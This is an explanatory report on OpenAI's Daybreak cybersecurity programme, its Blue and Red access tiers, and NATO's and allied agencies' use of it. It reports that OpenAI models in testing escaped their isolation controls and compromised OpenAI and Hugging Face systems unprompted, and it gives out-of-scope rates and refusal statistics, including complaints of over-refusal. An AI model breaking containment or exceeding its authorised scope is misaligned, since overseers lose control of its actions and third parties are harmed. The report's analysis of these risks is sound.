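# OpenAI's cybersecurity AI for NATO and allied cyber agencies (November 2026)

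## What OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that NATO is one of the users of Daybreak. Daybreak is both OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products and the programme through which approved defenders can use its models for security work. The announcement, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, has one part on NATO and another on allied governments.

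In the first part, OpenAI writes that it works with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs and protects the alliance's networks, to give NATO's "core institutions" access to "advanced cybersecurity models". NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or part of one. Approved users of Daybreak can have the models review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm suspected flaws, and write and test fixes.

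The announcement also lists users in allied governments. According to EconoTimes' point-by-point account, *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA used OpenAI's models to identify four flaws in software that EU institutions run, all of which now have fixes available. Poland's incident response team, CERT Polska, used the models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers. National agencies in France and Germany have received cyber models, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to help defend civilian infrastructure. Neither the EconoTimes article nor Zorz's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports any results from France, Germany or Ukraine.

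Much of this had been under way for months. In March, Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* described talks about putting OpenAI's models on NATO's unclassified networks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had at first seemed to say the talks covered all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him. Stan (2026), in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*, reported that OpenAI had opened Daybreak to Ukraine in September. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, published that month, described a pilot with an American body that shares threat intelligence with thousands of public organisations, including water utilities, hospitals and schools.

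The news came out during NATO Edge, a conference on technology and digital defence in Izmir, Türkiye (ABC Nyheter, *Nato samarbeider med OpenAI om datasikkerhet*, 2026). Radmila Shekerinska, the alliance's deputy secretary general, used her speech there to urge member governments, tech firms and arms makers to work together more closely (NATO, 2026). NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that NATO leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) reports that his agency is targeting €2.7 billion in business opportunities over two years. With that much business in prospect, OpenAI's text can reasonably be read partly as a sales document.

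### The bodies involved

NCIA belongs to NATO. The member states supervise it through a board, which reports to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, however, is outside NATO's chain of command. NATO accredits it, but the countries that sponsor it fund and steer it. The centre organises Crossed Swords, the exercise at which participants built AI agents with Daybreak earlier in November.

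ENISA and CERT-EU are EU bodies and take no instructions from NATO, although most EU countries are also NATO members. ENISA advises the member states and the EU institutions on cybersecurity, and the member states and the European Commission sit on its management board. CERT-EU handles security incidents for the EU institutions, and a board drawn from those institutions oversees it.

The remaining users answer to national governments. CERT Polska is part of NASK, a state research institute under Poland's digital ministry. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, comes under the prime minister's office, and its German counterpart, the Federal Office for Information Security, comes under the interior ministry. The last user is Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, and Ukraine is in neither NATO nor the EU. "NATO and allied" in OpenAI's title therefore covers NATO, the EU and several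 states, and a result from one of them does not carry over to the others.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should not allow. Suppose a town library lets people reserve study rooms on its website, using a free booking program that two volunteers wrote. A visitor who reserves a room gets a confirmation page whose address ends in a number, such as 4117. If she changes it to 4116, she sees the previous visitor's reservation, with his name and telephone number. The vulnerability is that the program doesn't check whether the person viewing a reservation is allowed to see it.

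Someone first has to find the flaw, either by experimenting with the address or by reading the code and noticing that the check is missing. To confirm it, she installs the program on her own computer, creates two accounts and tries to read one account's reservation from the other. Many suspected flaws are ruled out at this stage because another part of the program blocks the request. If the test succeeds, she reports the flaw to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software, who in this case are the two volunteers. They judge whether she is right, write a repair, check that ordinary bookings still work and release a new version. The flaw remains in the library's copy until someone there installs the new version.

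She writes to the volunteers privately, and nobody publishes the details until the fix is available. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. They do it because a description of the flaw would also show people how to abuse it while every library that uses the program is still exposed.

When the flaw becomes public, it usually has a CVE number, an identifier from a public numbering system for known vulnerabilities. The number lets the library's IT contractor, the maker of a security scanner and a journalist confirm they mean the same flaw, but it does not prove that the flaw exists. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single source and found that AI had made up 54 of them. The fake entries had still reached the US government's official vulnerability database. A maintainer's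 confirmation is better evidence than a CVE number because it means someone who knows the code has looked at the claim.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. The fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for reported flaws at the start of February, after receiving many reports about functions and crashes that did not exist. The quality of reports has since gone up, and the volume has stayed high. He now finds AI very good at spotting bugs but still weak on security context, so a polished and technically correct report may describe a real bug that is of no use to an attacker.

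Delays in installing patches are longer still. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026), an article on an ENISA report, states that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. A model that only finds flaws faster would therefore lengthen the maintainers' queue and do nothing for a library whose contractor visits once a quarter. OpenAI also lists help with checking and repairing among Daybreak's uses, and that help matters more than a raw count of findings would suggest.

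AI agents now do much of this work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a scanner. Given the booking program, an agent could read the code, start a private copy, create the two accounts, request page 4116 from the wrong one, and give a person the result with a draft repair. Spider's Web's *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which the specialist assigns a series of actions and then assesses the results. Every step uses tokens, because the model reads code and its own earlier output and writes the next command. Spider's Web points out that the amount of data NATO processes does not measure how many vulnerabilities it has removed.

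### Why the same skill serves attackers

An attacker who wants the library's telephone numbers starts the same way as the researcher, by looking for the missing check and confirming that the trick works. After that, she writes to the volunteers and he starts downloading. A model that is good at those first two steps is useful to both of them, and the request doesn't reliably show which one it is helping.

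The repair also helps the attacker, who can compare the old version of the program with the new one to find the hole, then use it against every library that has not yet updated. AI also speeds up that comparison. A week before OpenAI's announcement, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported ENISA's warning that the time for exploitation is shrinking.

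OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* that malicious actors are using the same capabilities that help defenders. In October it argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. The company gives an example of the danger from its own tests of its models' hacking ability. During testing with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

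Vetted access gives approved defenders answers to security requests that a model would decline for ordinary users, and their approval tier determines how far they can go. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that the aim is to help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities "before attackers can exploit them". The argument is sound within its limits, but it is also an argument for governments to buy soon, made by a company that sells the tools.

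### Who said what

Nearly everything public about NATO's own use, including the token figure, comes from OpenAI. NATO's side comes mainly from Browne, whose remarks OpenAI included in its announcement. *Учения у границ России* (Сучу, 2026), a Russian translation of an article from the American magazine The National Interest, reports them at length. Browne calls the models a major step forward and expects them to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities and new threats. He adds that the agency will learn from wider use what the models cost to run and how competing products compare, which suggests that NCIA has not settled on one supplier for good. His remarks confirm that NATO uses the models but include no count of flaws found or fixed.

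The EU and Polish claims are better supported. OpenAI's figures for the EU's review of software projects come from a joint report that ENISA and CERT-EU published in November. In the Polish case, MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they block the attacks it had seen.

The phrase "most advanced" comes from a headline on the news site Defense One, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI itself describes what NATO's institutions get as "advanced cybersecurity models". It also uses "frontier models", the industry's term for the leading models of the day, which does not identify a particular one. Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes names a model. It is therefore unclear whether NATO has the strongest cyber model that OpenAI offers or a lesser one.

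Other changes are smaller, but all simplify the news. Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak* (2026) puts NATO's access in the future, although OpenAI describes use that has already happened, and drops the "up to" from the token figure. Сучу gives the figure as "about" 300 billion and treats Daybreak as a single model. ABC Nyheter refers to an agreement and Euronews' *OpenAI proporciona inteligencia artificial a la OTAN para combatir ciberataques* (2026) to a partnership, but OpenAI says only that it "works with" NCIA. Zorz and EconoTimes mention no contract, price or duration.

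The summary line of Zorz's article on NATO, which appears in search results and shared links, combines two figures in one sentence, NATO's 300 billion tokens a month and the 95% of assessed AI-flagged issues that maintainers confirmed. Anyone who reads only that line is likely to take both for NATO results, though the article itself separates them. The 95% comes from the EU review, in which ENISA and CERT-EU ran several companies' models on 27 software projects and maintainers assessed 88 potential issues. It doesn't measure OpenAI's tools alone, and EconoTimes notes that the company gave no separate rate for them. Neither article reports a confirmation rate for NATO's work.

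## How Daybreak decides who may use which model

Before a Daybreak user can get more than an ordinary account offers, OpenAI must approve the user's organisation and an administrator there must select the user. The user then has to switch the access on. The rules below are from OpenAI's help page for the programme as of late November 2026.

### From application to request

Individuals apply through a web form, companies apply within the product they already use, and governments use a separate form. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both the API, which lets a customer's own programs call the models, and ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

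Governments apply through a separate form but do not necessarily face a separate standard. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported in April that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. Access has since become easier in the United States. In a September announcement on US government access, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government entity for Blue at half the usual price. Those entities can also request Red at full price.

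During the review, OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security work, planned defensive tasks and workspace, and for any information that helps verify the applicant. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A purchase contract does not guarantee approval. Approval for Blue does not imply approval for Red, which requires a separate eligibility decision, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

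Daybreak is off by default, so approval alone does not give staff access. For ChatGPT and Codex, the workspace owner grants access to particular roles or groups. For the API, an owner turns it on for individual projects, but cannot do so for the default project. OpenAI tells customers not to enable it for any project that serves the public.

As the last step, approved users must turn the access on themselves. The Codex app has a Daybreak toggle that is off by default, and a program that calls the newer models through the API must specify the access in its request. Otherwise the ordinary safeguards apply. The switch does little against a malicious employee, who can turn it on, but it is more useful against accidents. A programmer who spends most of her week on ordinary code won't leave an agent running with loosened safeguards just because somebody approved her for security work months ago.

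### What each tier receives

OpenAI calls the more permissive setting for approved users "reduced refusals". Blue access is for everyday defence, such as sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Red access is for authorised attack testing and controlled vulnerability research. Only Red includes the GPT Cyber models, which OpenAI trains for security work. People without Blue or Red access can still use the general models to review code for flaws and write fixes.

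| Model | Standard user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
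| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

On OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the same safeguards as anyone with an ordinary account. An organisation with only Blue access therefore has to use GPT-6 Sol or an older model if it wants fewer refusals.

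OpenAI's public statements had suggested broader access. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported on 5 November that the company was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. Under the help page's general rule, however, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Astra only inside an organisation that also holds Red. The extension may cover a group outside the general rule, or it may not have taken effect.

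Red differs from Blue in more than the capability of its model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on. The Cyber model was better at turning known flaws into exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of a flaw. But it scored worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. On a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 steps, the general model did best. In that generation, the models differed more in which requests they would carry out than in how capable they were.

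OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. According to Riley, neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

NATO's tier and models are undisclosed. The phrase "advanced cybersecurity models" in OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that the tier is Red. Blue consists of general models, but OpenAI also uses "Daybreak cyber models" for everything the programme offers, and an organisation can hold both tiers. The Polish case is clearer because CERT Polska used GPT-5.5-Cyber, which now belongs to Red.

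### One request at three levels

In an invented example, a tester working for the town has installed a private copy of the library's booking program and read the login code. She suspects that a visitor could open the administrator's page without a password by altering a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each visit. The volunteers who maintain the program are busy, so she wants proof and asks for a script that gets into her copy as the administrator without the password.

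On a standard account she would probably fail, because OpenAI's system-level safeguards screen security requests and the model is also trained to decline some of them. She might still get an explanation of the weak check and a suggested repair.

With Blue and GPT-5.6 Sol, the system-level screening no longer applies. The model could now review the login code with her, judge whether her suspicion is plausible, repair the check and write a test to confirm that the repaired version rejects the altered cookie. It might still decline to write the script that breaks in, because Blue doesn't change the model's training. If she switched to GPT-6.2 Astra hoping for a better answer, standard safeguards would apply again.

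With Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber she would very likely get the script. An agent could also run it against her copy and record the results, which she could send to the volunteers with the draft repair. She would still need permission to try it on any library's live website.

These outcomes are guesses about a single request, but OpenAI has measured how often its models answer advanced requests, including ones about bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a system and chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%.

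Removing the outer screening raised the response rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, so the model's training accounted for nearly all the refusals on requests of this kind. Blue may still be useful, because OpenAI chose these requests for being difficult to permit, and most defensive work is milder. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* obscures this by describing them as the requests defenders usually make when analysing code. The test also counts every response, whether or not it is correct. The 95.0% is unrelated to the 95% of assessed issues that maintainers confirmed in the EU review.

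One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a complete macOS program that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. The request contains nothing about whose computer it is or who gave permission. A thief who steals login sessions would want the same program, so for requests like this, protection depends almost entirely on who has access and what OpenAI notices afterwards.

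### What approval does not allow

Daybreak users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. The customer is responsible for staying within that limit. According to OpenAI's help page, customers also may not resell their access, share it with outsiders or build it into a product that the public uses.

An organisation without its own approval can hire a company that has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the partners that may use the models in services for their customers. Customers receive the results but don't get access to the models themselves. This may be the more realistic option for a small agency, if it can afford the service, because the partner also supplies people who know how to judge a finding.

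For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI must also approve the organisation for that particular model and verify its security setup. API requests must come from network addresses on an agreed list, so a stolen API key would not normally work from an attacker's own computer. Since 1 September, OpenAI has also required hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login, on individual accounts.

Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, an arrangement some customers have under which OpenAI does not store what they send and receive. In April, OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that access to the more permissive models might come with limits on uses it cannot monitor. A cyber agency has good reason to keep its code and incident records out of a supplier's storage, but to catch abuse, OpenAI needs some view of what a permissive model is doing.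 For GPT-6 Cyber, a project with zero data retention has to set up an additional arrangement, Private Safety Processing.

Some safeguards can block a request even under Red, so TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* exaggerates when it describes the tier as having "almost no safeguards".

None of these checks on people would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which no user had ordered. To prevent such incidents, OpenAI has to rely on training and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the new model was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The company tested this by giving the model a hard task surrounded by services that were easy to break into but off limits. According to Riley, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed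 the test itself, around an incident it already knew about. GPT-5.6-Cyber also remains the specialised model that every Red customer can use.

### From Trusted Access to Blue and Red

The programme began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request whose purpose is hard to tell. Because of this ambiguity, rules against harmful requests had also hindered honest work, so OpenAI decided to consider the person as well as the request. Users could verify their identity, and security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

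OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, the first of four specialised models this year. It refused fewer requests than the general version and could examine compiled software, the form in which most commercial programs are sold, without the source code. OpenAI offered it only to users in the highest of several new tiers, and said it was extending the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated the principle that defenders should get broad access, with the level depending on trust, validation and safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported that by the end of the month the company was promising to bring in governments "at every level". OpenAI had already begun briefing the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership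 of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Daybreak followed in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes its three original levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, verified defenders got the same model under Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was for specialised work such as authorised attack testing. On 10 August OpenAI turned the two upper levels into Blue and Red and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red.

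OpenAI had already used that model on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them privately, and Google fixed the problem. OpenAI says the model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a widely used operating system, and that these could give an attacker higher privileges.

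On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing work on Astra, a stronger model, and tightening security around it. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* attributed this to Astra reaching critical hacking abilities during safety testing. At the time, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company could not rule out such abilities.

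It confirmed them on 1 September. "Critical" is the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that started when a browser opened a web file and ended with commands running on the computer itself.

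OpenAI released Astra that month but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. OpenAI said access through Blue would come later. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra behaves better overall, but its written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. Blue users still get standard safeguards on Astra, probably because of its Critical rating.

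OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, to a select group of Red customers on 5 November and said that all Red customers would get it over the following weeks. In an early trial on Firefox, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity.

### The case for vetting and its critics

Vetting can only delay attackers from getting such capabilities. OpenAI already expected in February that other companies would soon make cyber-capable models widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. Google and Anthropic also limit some cyber capabilities to vetted users, but a determined attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before equivalent models spread.

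O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts restricted access as a practical response to a model that can write exploits as well as patches, because open release would invite misuse faster than maintainers could review code. His objections concern what happens to defenders in the meantime.

Refusals are the most common complaint. Axios reports that many defenders, including some already in the programme, have met high refusal rates across the leading AI models. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for vetted specialists, did not answer more than four in ten of the advanced test requests, and OpenAI says researchers complained of persistent refusals. Security teams have long attacked their own systems to find weaknesses. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI developers who avoid anything offensive deprive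 defenders of this method while attacks by AI agents become inevitable.

OpenAI said before Astra's release that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a fairly convincing answer to this problem for organisations with Red, but the complaint still stands for everyone else.

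O'Shei is more concerned about which organisations those are. He argues that large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work but depend on open-source projects with no security budget, whose maintainers then face automated flaw-hunting without the same tools. He gives no figures, but the rules partly support his argument. The two volunteers behind the booking program could apply for Blue as individuals. They could not apply for Red, which is open only to organisations, with some exceptions, so they would be unable to use either of the current Cyber models. In August, OpenAI still described both tiers as available to approved individuals.

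OpenAI has responded mainly with funding. On 3 September it committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority. The offer starts in the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to extend it to partner countries in the following weeks. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding or model access.

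The billion consists largely of access to OpenAI's services. This addresses the price, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that these organisations have also long lacked staff and time. A water utility with one overworked technician gains little from a large allowance of tokens. OpenAI evidently knows this, because the plan includes training and hands-on help, starting with the pilot for American public bodies.

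A smaller project answers O'Shei more directly. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits look for flaws in open-source software, have experts check the findings, and send maintainers tested repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports 1,885 issues across 65 projects and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers have accepted. A tested repair helps a volunteer more than access to a model would, since most of the work is already done when it arrives. Still, 65 projects are very few, given that open source underpins 70–90% of modern software by an estimate on the same page.

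Axios has called OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity's "kingmakers", and a security firm without Red is at a disadvantage against a competitor that has it. OpenAI rejects that role, writing in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and more automation over time.

The current criteria only partly fit that promise. OpenAI can check an applicant's identity objectively, but whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem is a matter of opinion, and a multinational security company can make that case more easily than a town's IT department. The help page contains no thresholds for these judgements and no appeal procedure. In September OpenAI said it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, but it did not say how many applicants it had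 turned down, so outsiders cannot check whether small ones fare worse.

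## NATO's communications agency and 300 billion tokens a month

The communications agency, NCIA, supplies NATO's headquarters, military commands and smaller bodies with networks, software and technical support. It had 156 service agreements, together worth €440.9 million, according to its annual report for 2025. The agency aims to break even, so it charges customers what their services cost. Dylan Browne has been its general manager since December 2025.

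### The systems it protects

NCIA provides a cloud environment where more than 11,000 NATO and allied users do their everyday work. It is also preparing a cloud network for material marked NATO Restricted, the alliance's lowest level of classification, and merging several NATO Secret networks into one that serves 32 locations. The agency's software includes tools for missile defence and for planning operations. Its NATO Cyber Security Centre watches for threats to these systems and coordinates the response to break-ins.

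It is unclear which of these systems OpenAI's models help to protect. The talks in March concerned only unclassified networks. That limit would not rule out work on software for classified systems, because a model can review a program's code without being connected to the network the program runs on.

The uses OpenAI has disclosed are also general, since it lists them for Daybreak as a whole. OpenAI says its work with NATO builds expertise in the multinational teams that protect allied networks, according to EconoTimes. The company also says it has followed NATO's principle of responsible and safe AI use, Anadolu Ajansı reports.

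On 2 December, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) was slightly more specific, reporting that the alliance is using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Daybreak is meant for this, but other companies' tools could also do it. NCIA's annual report reviews 2025, so it unsurprisingly does not mention OpenAI, but it does record other uses of AI, including an assistant for operational planners.

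### Reading the figure

OpenAI says NATO has used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month", and most of the words around the number qualify it.

"Up to" means that 300 billion is a peak. If NATO had used 20, 40, 60, 150 and 300 billion tokens in five successive months, the claim would be true, but the average would be 114 billion. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether 300 billion was one busy month or is now the normal level. OpenAI also calls this NATO's "early use", which would be consistent with monthly use that is still rising.

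OpenAI's sentence does not define "raw", but it most likely means that the count includes every token each time a model processes it. This would greatly raise the count for AI agents, because a language model does not retain the previous request. At each step it has to process the instructions, the code it has opened and the results of its earlier commands again, so one page of code can be counted a hundred times.

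Input is the text a model reads, and output is the text it writes. Security work usually involves far more input, since an agent may read several long files before it writes a one-line command. OpenAI counts the two together, although suppliers normally charge several times more for output than for input.

The total is for NATO, not necessarily for NCIA alone. Neither EconoTimes nor Zorz names the "core institutions" that have access or breaks down the total by institution.

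### How much work that could be

Over a 30-day month, 300 billion tokens come to 10 billion a day, or an average of about 116,000 a second. The kinds of task that use these tokens are not public, so the calculations that follow are illustrations.

Most of the tokens probably come from agents or other automated programs, because people typing questions into a chat window could hardly produce 300 billion in a month. If each exchange consisted of 5,000 tokens of pasted code and a 1,000-token reply, the peak month would equal 50 million exchanges. Even if all 11,000 users of NCIA's cloud took part, each would need about 150 exchanges a day, including weekends.

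At an assumed 10 tokens per line of code, a million-line program is 10 million tokens long, so the peak month's tokens would be enough to read such a program 30,000 times. NATO is very unlikely to have reviewed 30,000 large programs, however, because agents do not just read each program through once.

A more realistic agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, then add 2,000 tokens at every step as it opens files, runs commands and notes the results. After 100 steps, its working text has grown to 210,000 tokens. The agent rereads this text at every step, and its average length is about 110,000 tokens, so the whole run uses about 11 million. The peak month's 300 billion tokens equal about 27,000 such runs.

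Only 210,000 of the 11 million tokens in each run were new, or about 2%. All 27,000 runs together would contain roughly 5.7 billion tokens of new text, about one-fiftieth of the 300 billion total. At the same 10 tokens a line, that would be 570 million lines, many of them the same code opened by different agents.

### An estimate of the bill

Each dollar of the average price per million tokens adds $300,000 to the cost of the peak month. The average price depends on the model, the share of tokens that are output, and above all how the supplier charges for repeated text. Suppliers can store some of the calculations a model makes when it first processes a passage, so processing it again takes less computing and customers may get a large discount.

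Suppose that a supplier charges $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million tokens of output, and takes 90% off the price of repeated input. These prices are assumptions for the sake of the sum, not OpenAI's price list or NATO's terms. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step, one 100-step run costs the following:

| Text in one run | Tokens | Cost without discount | Cost with discount |
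|---|---|---|---|
| Read for the first time | 210,000 | $1.05 | $1.05 |
| Read again | 10,790,000 | $53.95 | $5.40 |
| Written by the model | 50,000 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Total | 11,050,000 | $56.50 | $7.95 |

A month of 27,000 runs would cost about $1.5 million without the discount and $215,000 with it. A different mix of work could cost more. If a tenth of NATO's tokens were output, those tokens alone would cost $900,000 at the same prices.

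NATO may also have special terms, but it is not public whether it gets a discount like the one for American government bodies or a share of OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy.

Even at the higher estimate, twelve months of use would cost about $18 million, less than 2% of NCIA's total costs of €1.26 billion in 2025. Expert time to check the results may well cost more. If one run in ten produced a suspected flaw, and an expert needed four hours to check each one, the peak month would create 10,800 hours of checking, or full-time work for nearly 70 people. NATO may have far fewer suspected flaws than this, but a budget that covers only tokens would leave out much of the expense.

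### Costs, competitors and procurement

In his published remarks, Browne treats the token count mainly as information for a buyer. He says that as adoption grows, NCIA will better understand "token consumption, usage patterns and the underlying economics of AI models". He expects this to help the agency optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions.

NCIA could make some simple savings by giving routine log analysis to a cheaper model, stopping agents that are repeating themselves, or arranging requests so that more of the text qualifies for a discount. Usage records would also show how much of the cost came from each institution, which NCIA needs to know because it charges its customers at cost.

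Comparing suppliers is harder, because a low price per token can mislead. Suppose one company charges an average of $2 per million tokens and its competitor charges $4. If the first company's model uses 30 million tokens to find and prove a flaw and the second uses 10 million, the work costs $60 with the first model and $40 with the second. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so the same file can produce different counts. NCIA would learn most by giving several models the same tasks and comparing the cost of each confirmed result.

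The agency already buys in a way that suits such a comparison. In 2025 it put nearly all its requirements out to competition and awarded €1.27 billion in contracts, 37% more than the year before. It plans €2.7 billion in business opportunities over the next two years, which is about the same annual pace. According to EconoTimes, these include AI and cybersecurity. At NATO Edge, Browne invited suppliers from all 32 member states to make proposals.

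### Measuring security instead of effort

An agent can use millions of tokens without finding anything. In the library's booking program, an agent that tries the right page early might prove the flaw exists at its twelfth step, after using fewer than 300,000 tokens. Another might misread an error message, try variations of the same useless request for 100 steps and use 11 million tokens. The failed run would add about 40 times as many tokens to the monthly total as the successful one.

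Progress can lower the token count, because a better model might need fewer steps and a team that learns to give clearer instructions will waste fewer tokens. A rise from one month to the next could mean that NATO is checking more systems, or only that someone has started sending much longer files. A long, thorough search that finds no flaw is mildly reassuring, but the total doesn't show whether a search was thorough or just unfocused.

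DiMolfetta and Konkel's headline figure, a tenfold rise in NATO's cyberdefence spending, has the same weakness. It doesn't show whether the alliance's networks have become harder to attack.

It would be more useful than a token count to know how many flaws the responsible developers or manufacturers confirmed, how many NATO fixed, and how long the fixes took. For example, NATO might use 300 billion tokens in one month, report 400 suspected flaws, see 40 confirmed and fix 10. In another month it might use 100 billion tokens, report 60 suspected flaws, see 50 confirmed and fix 45. The second month would be better, unless the ten flaws fixed in the first were much more dangerous. The count should therefore include severity, because otherwise a team could improve its record by collecting trivial bugs. The EU review's 95% confirmation rate is one such measure, but it is not about NATO and covers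 only confirmation, not fixes.

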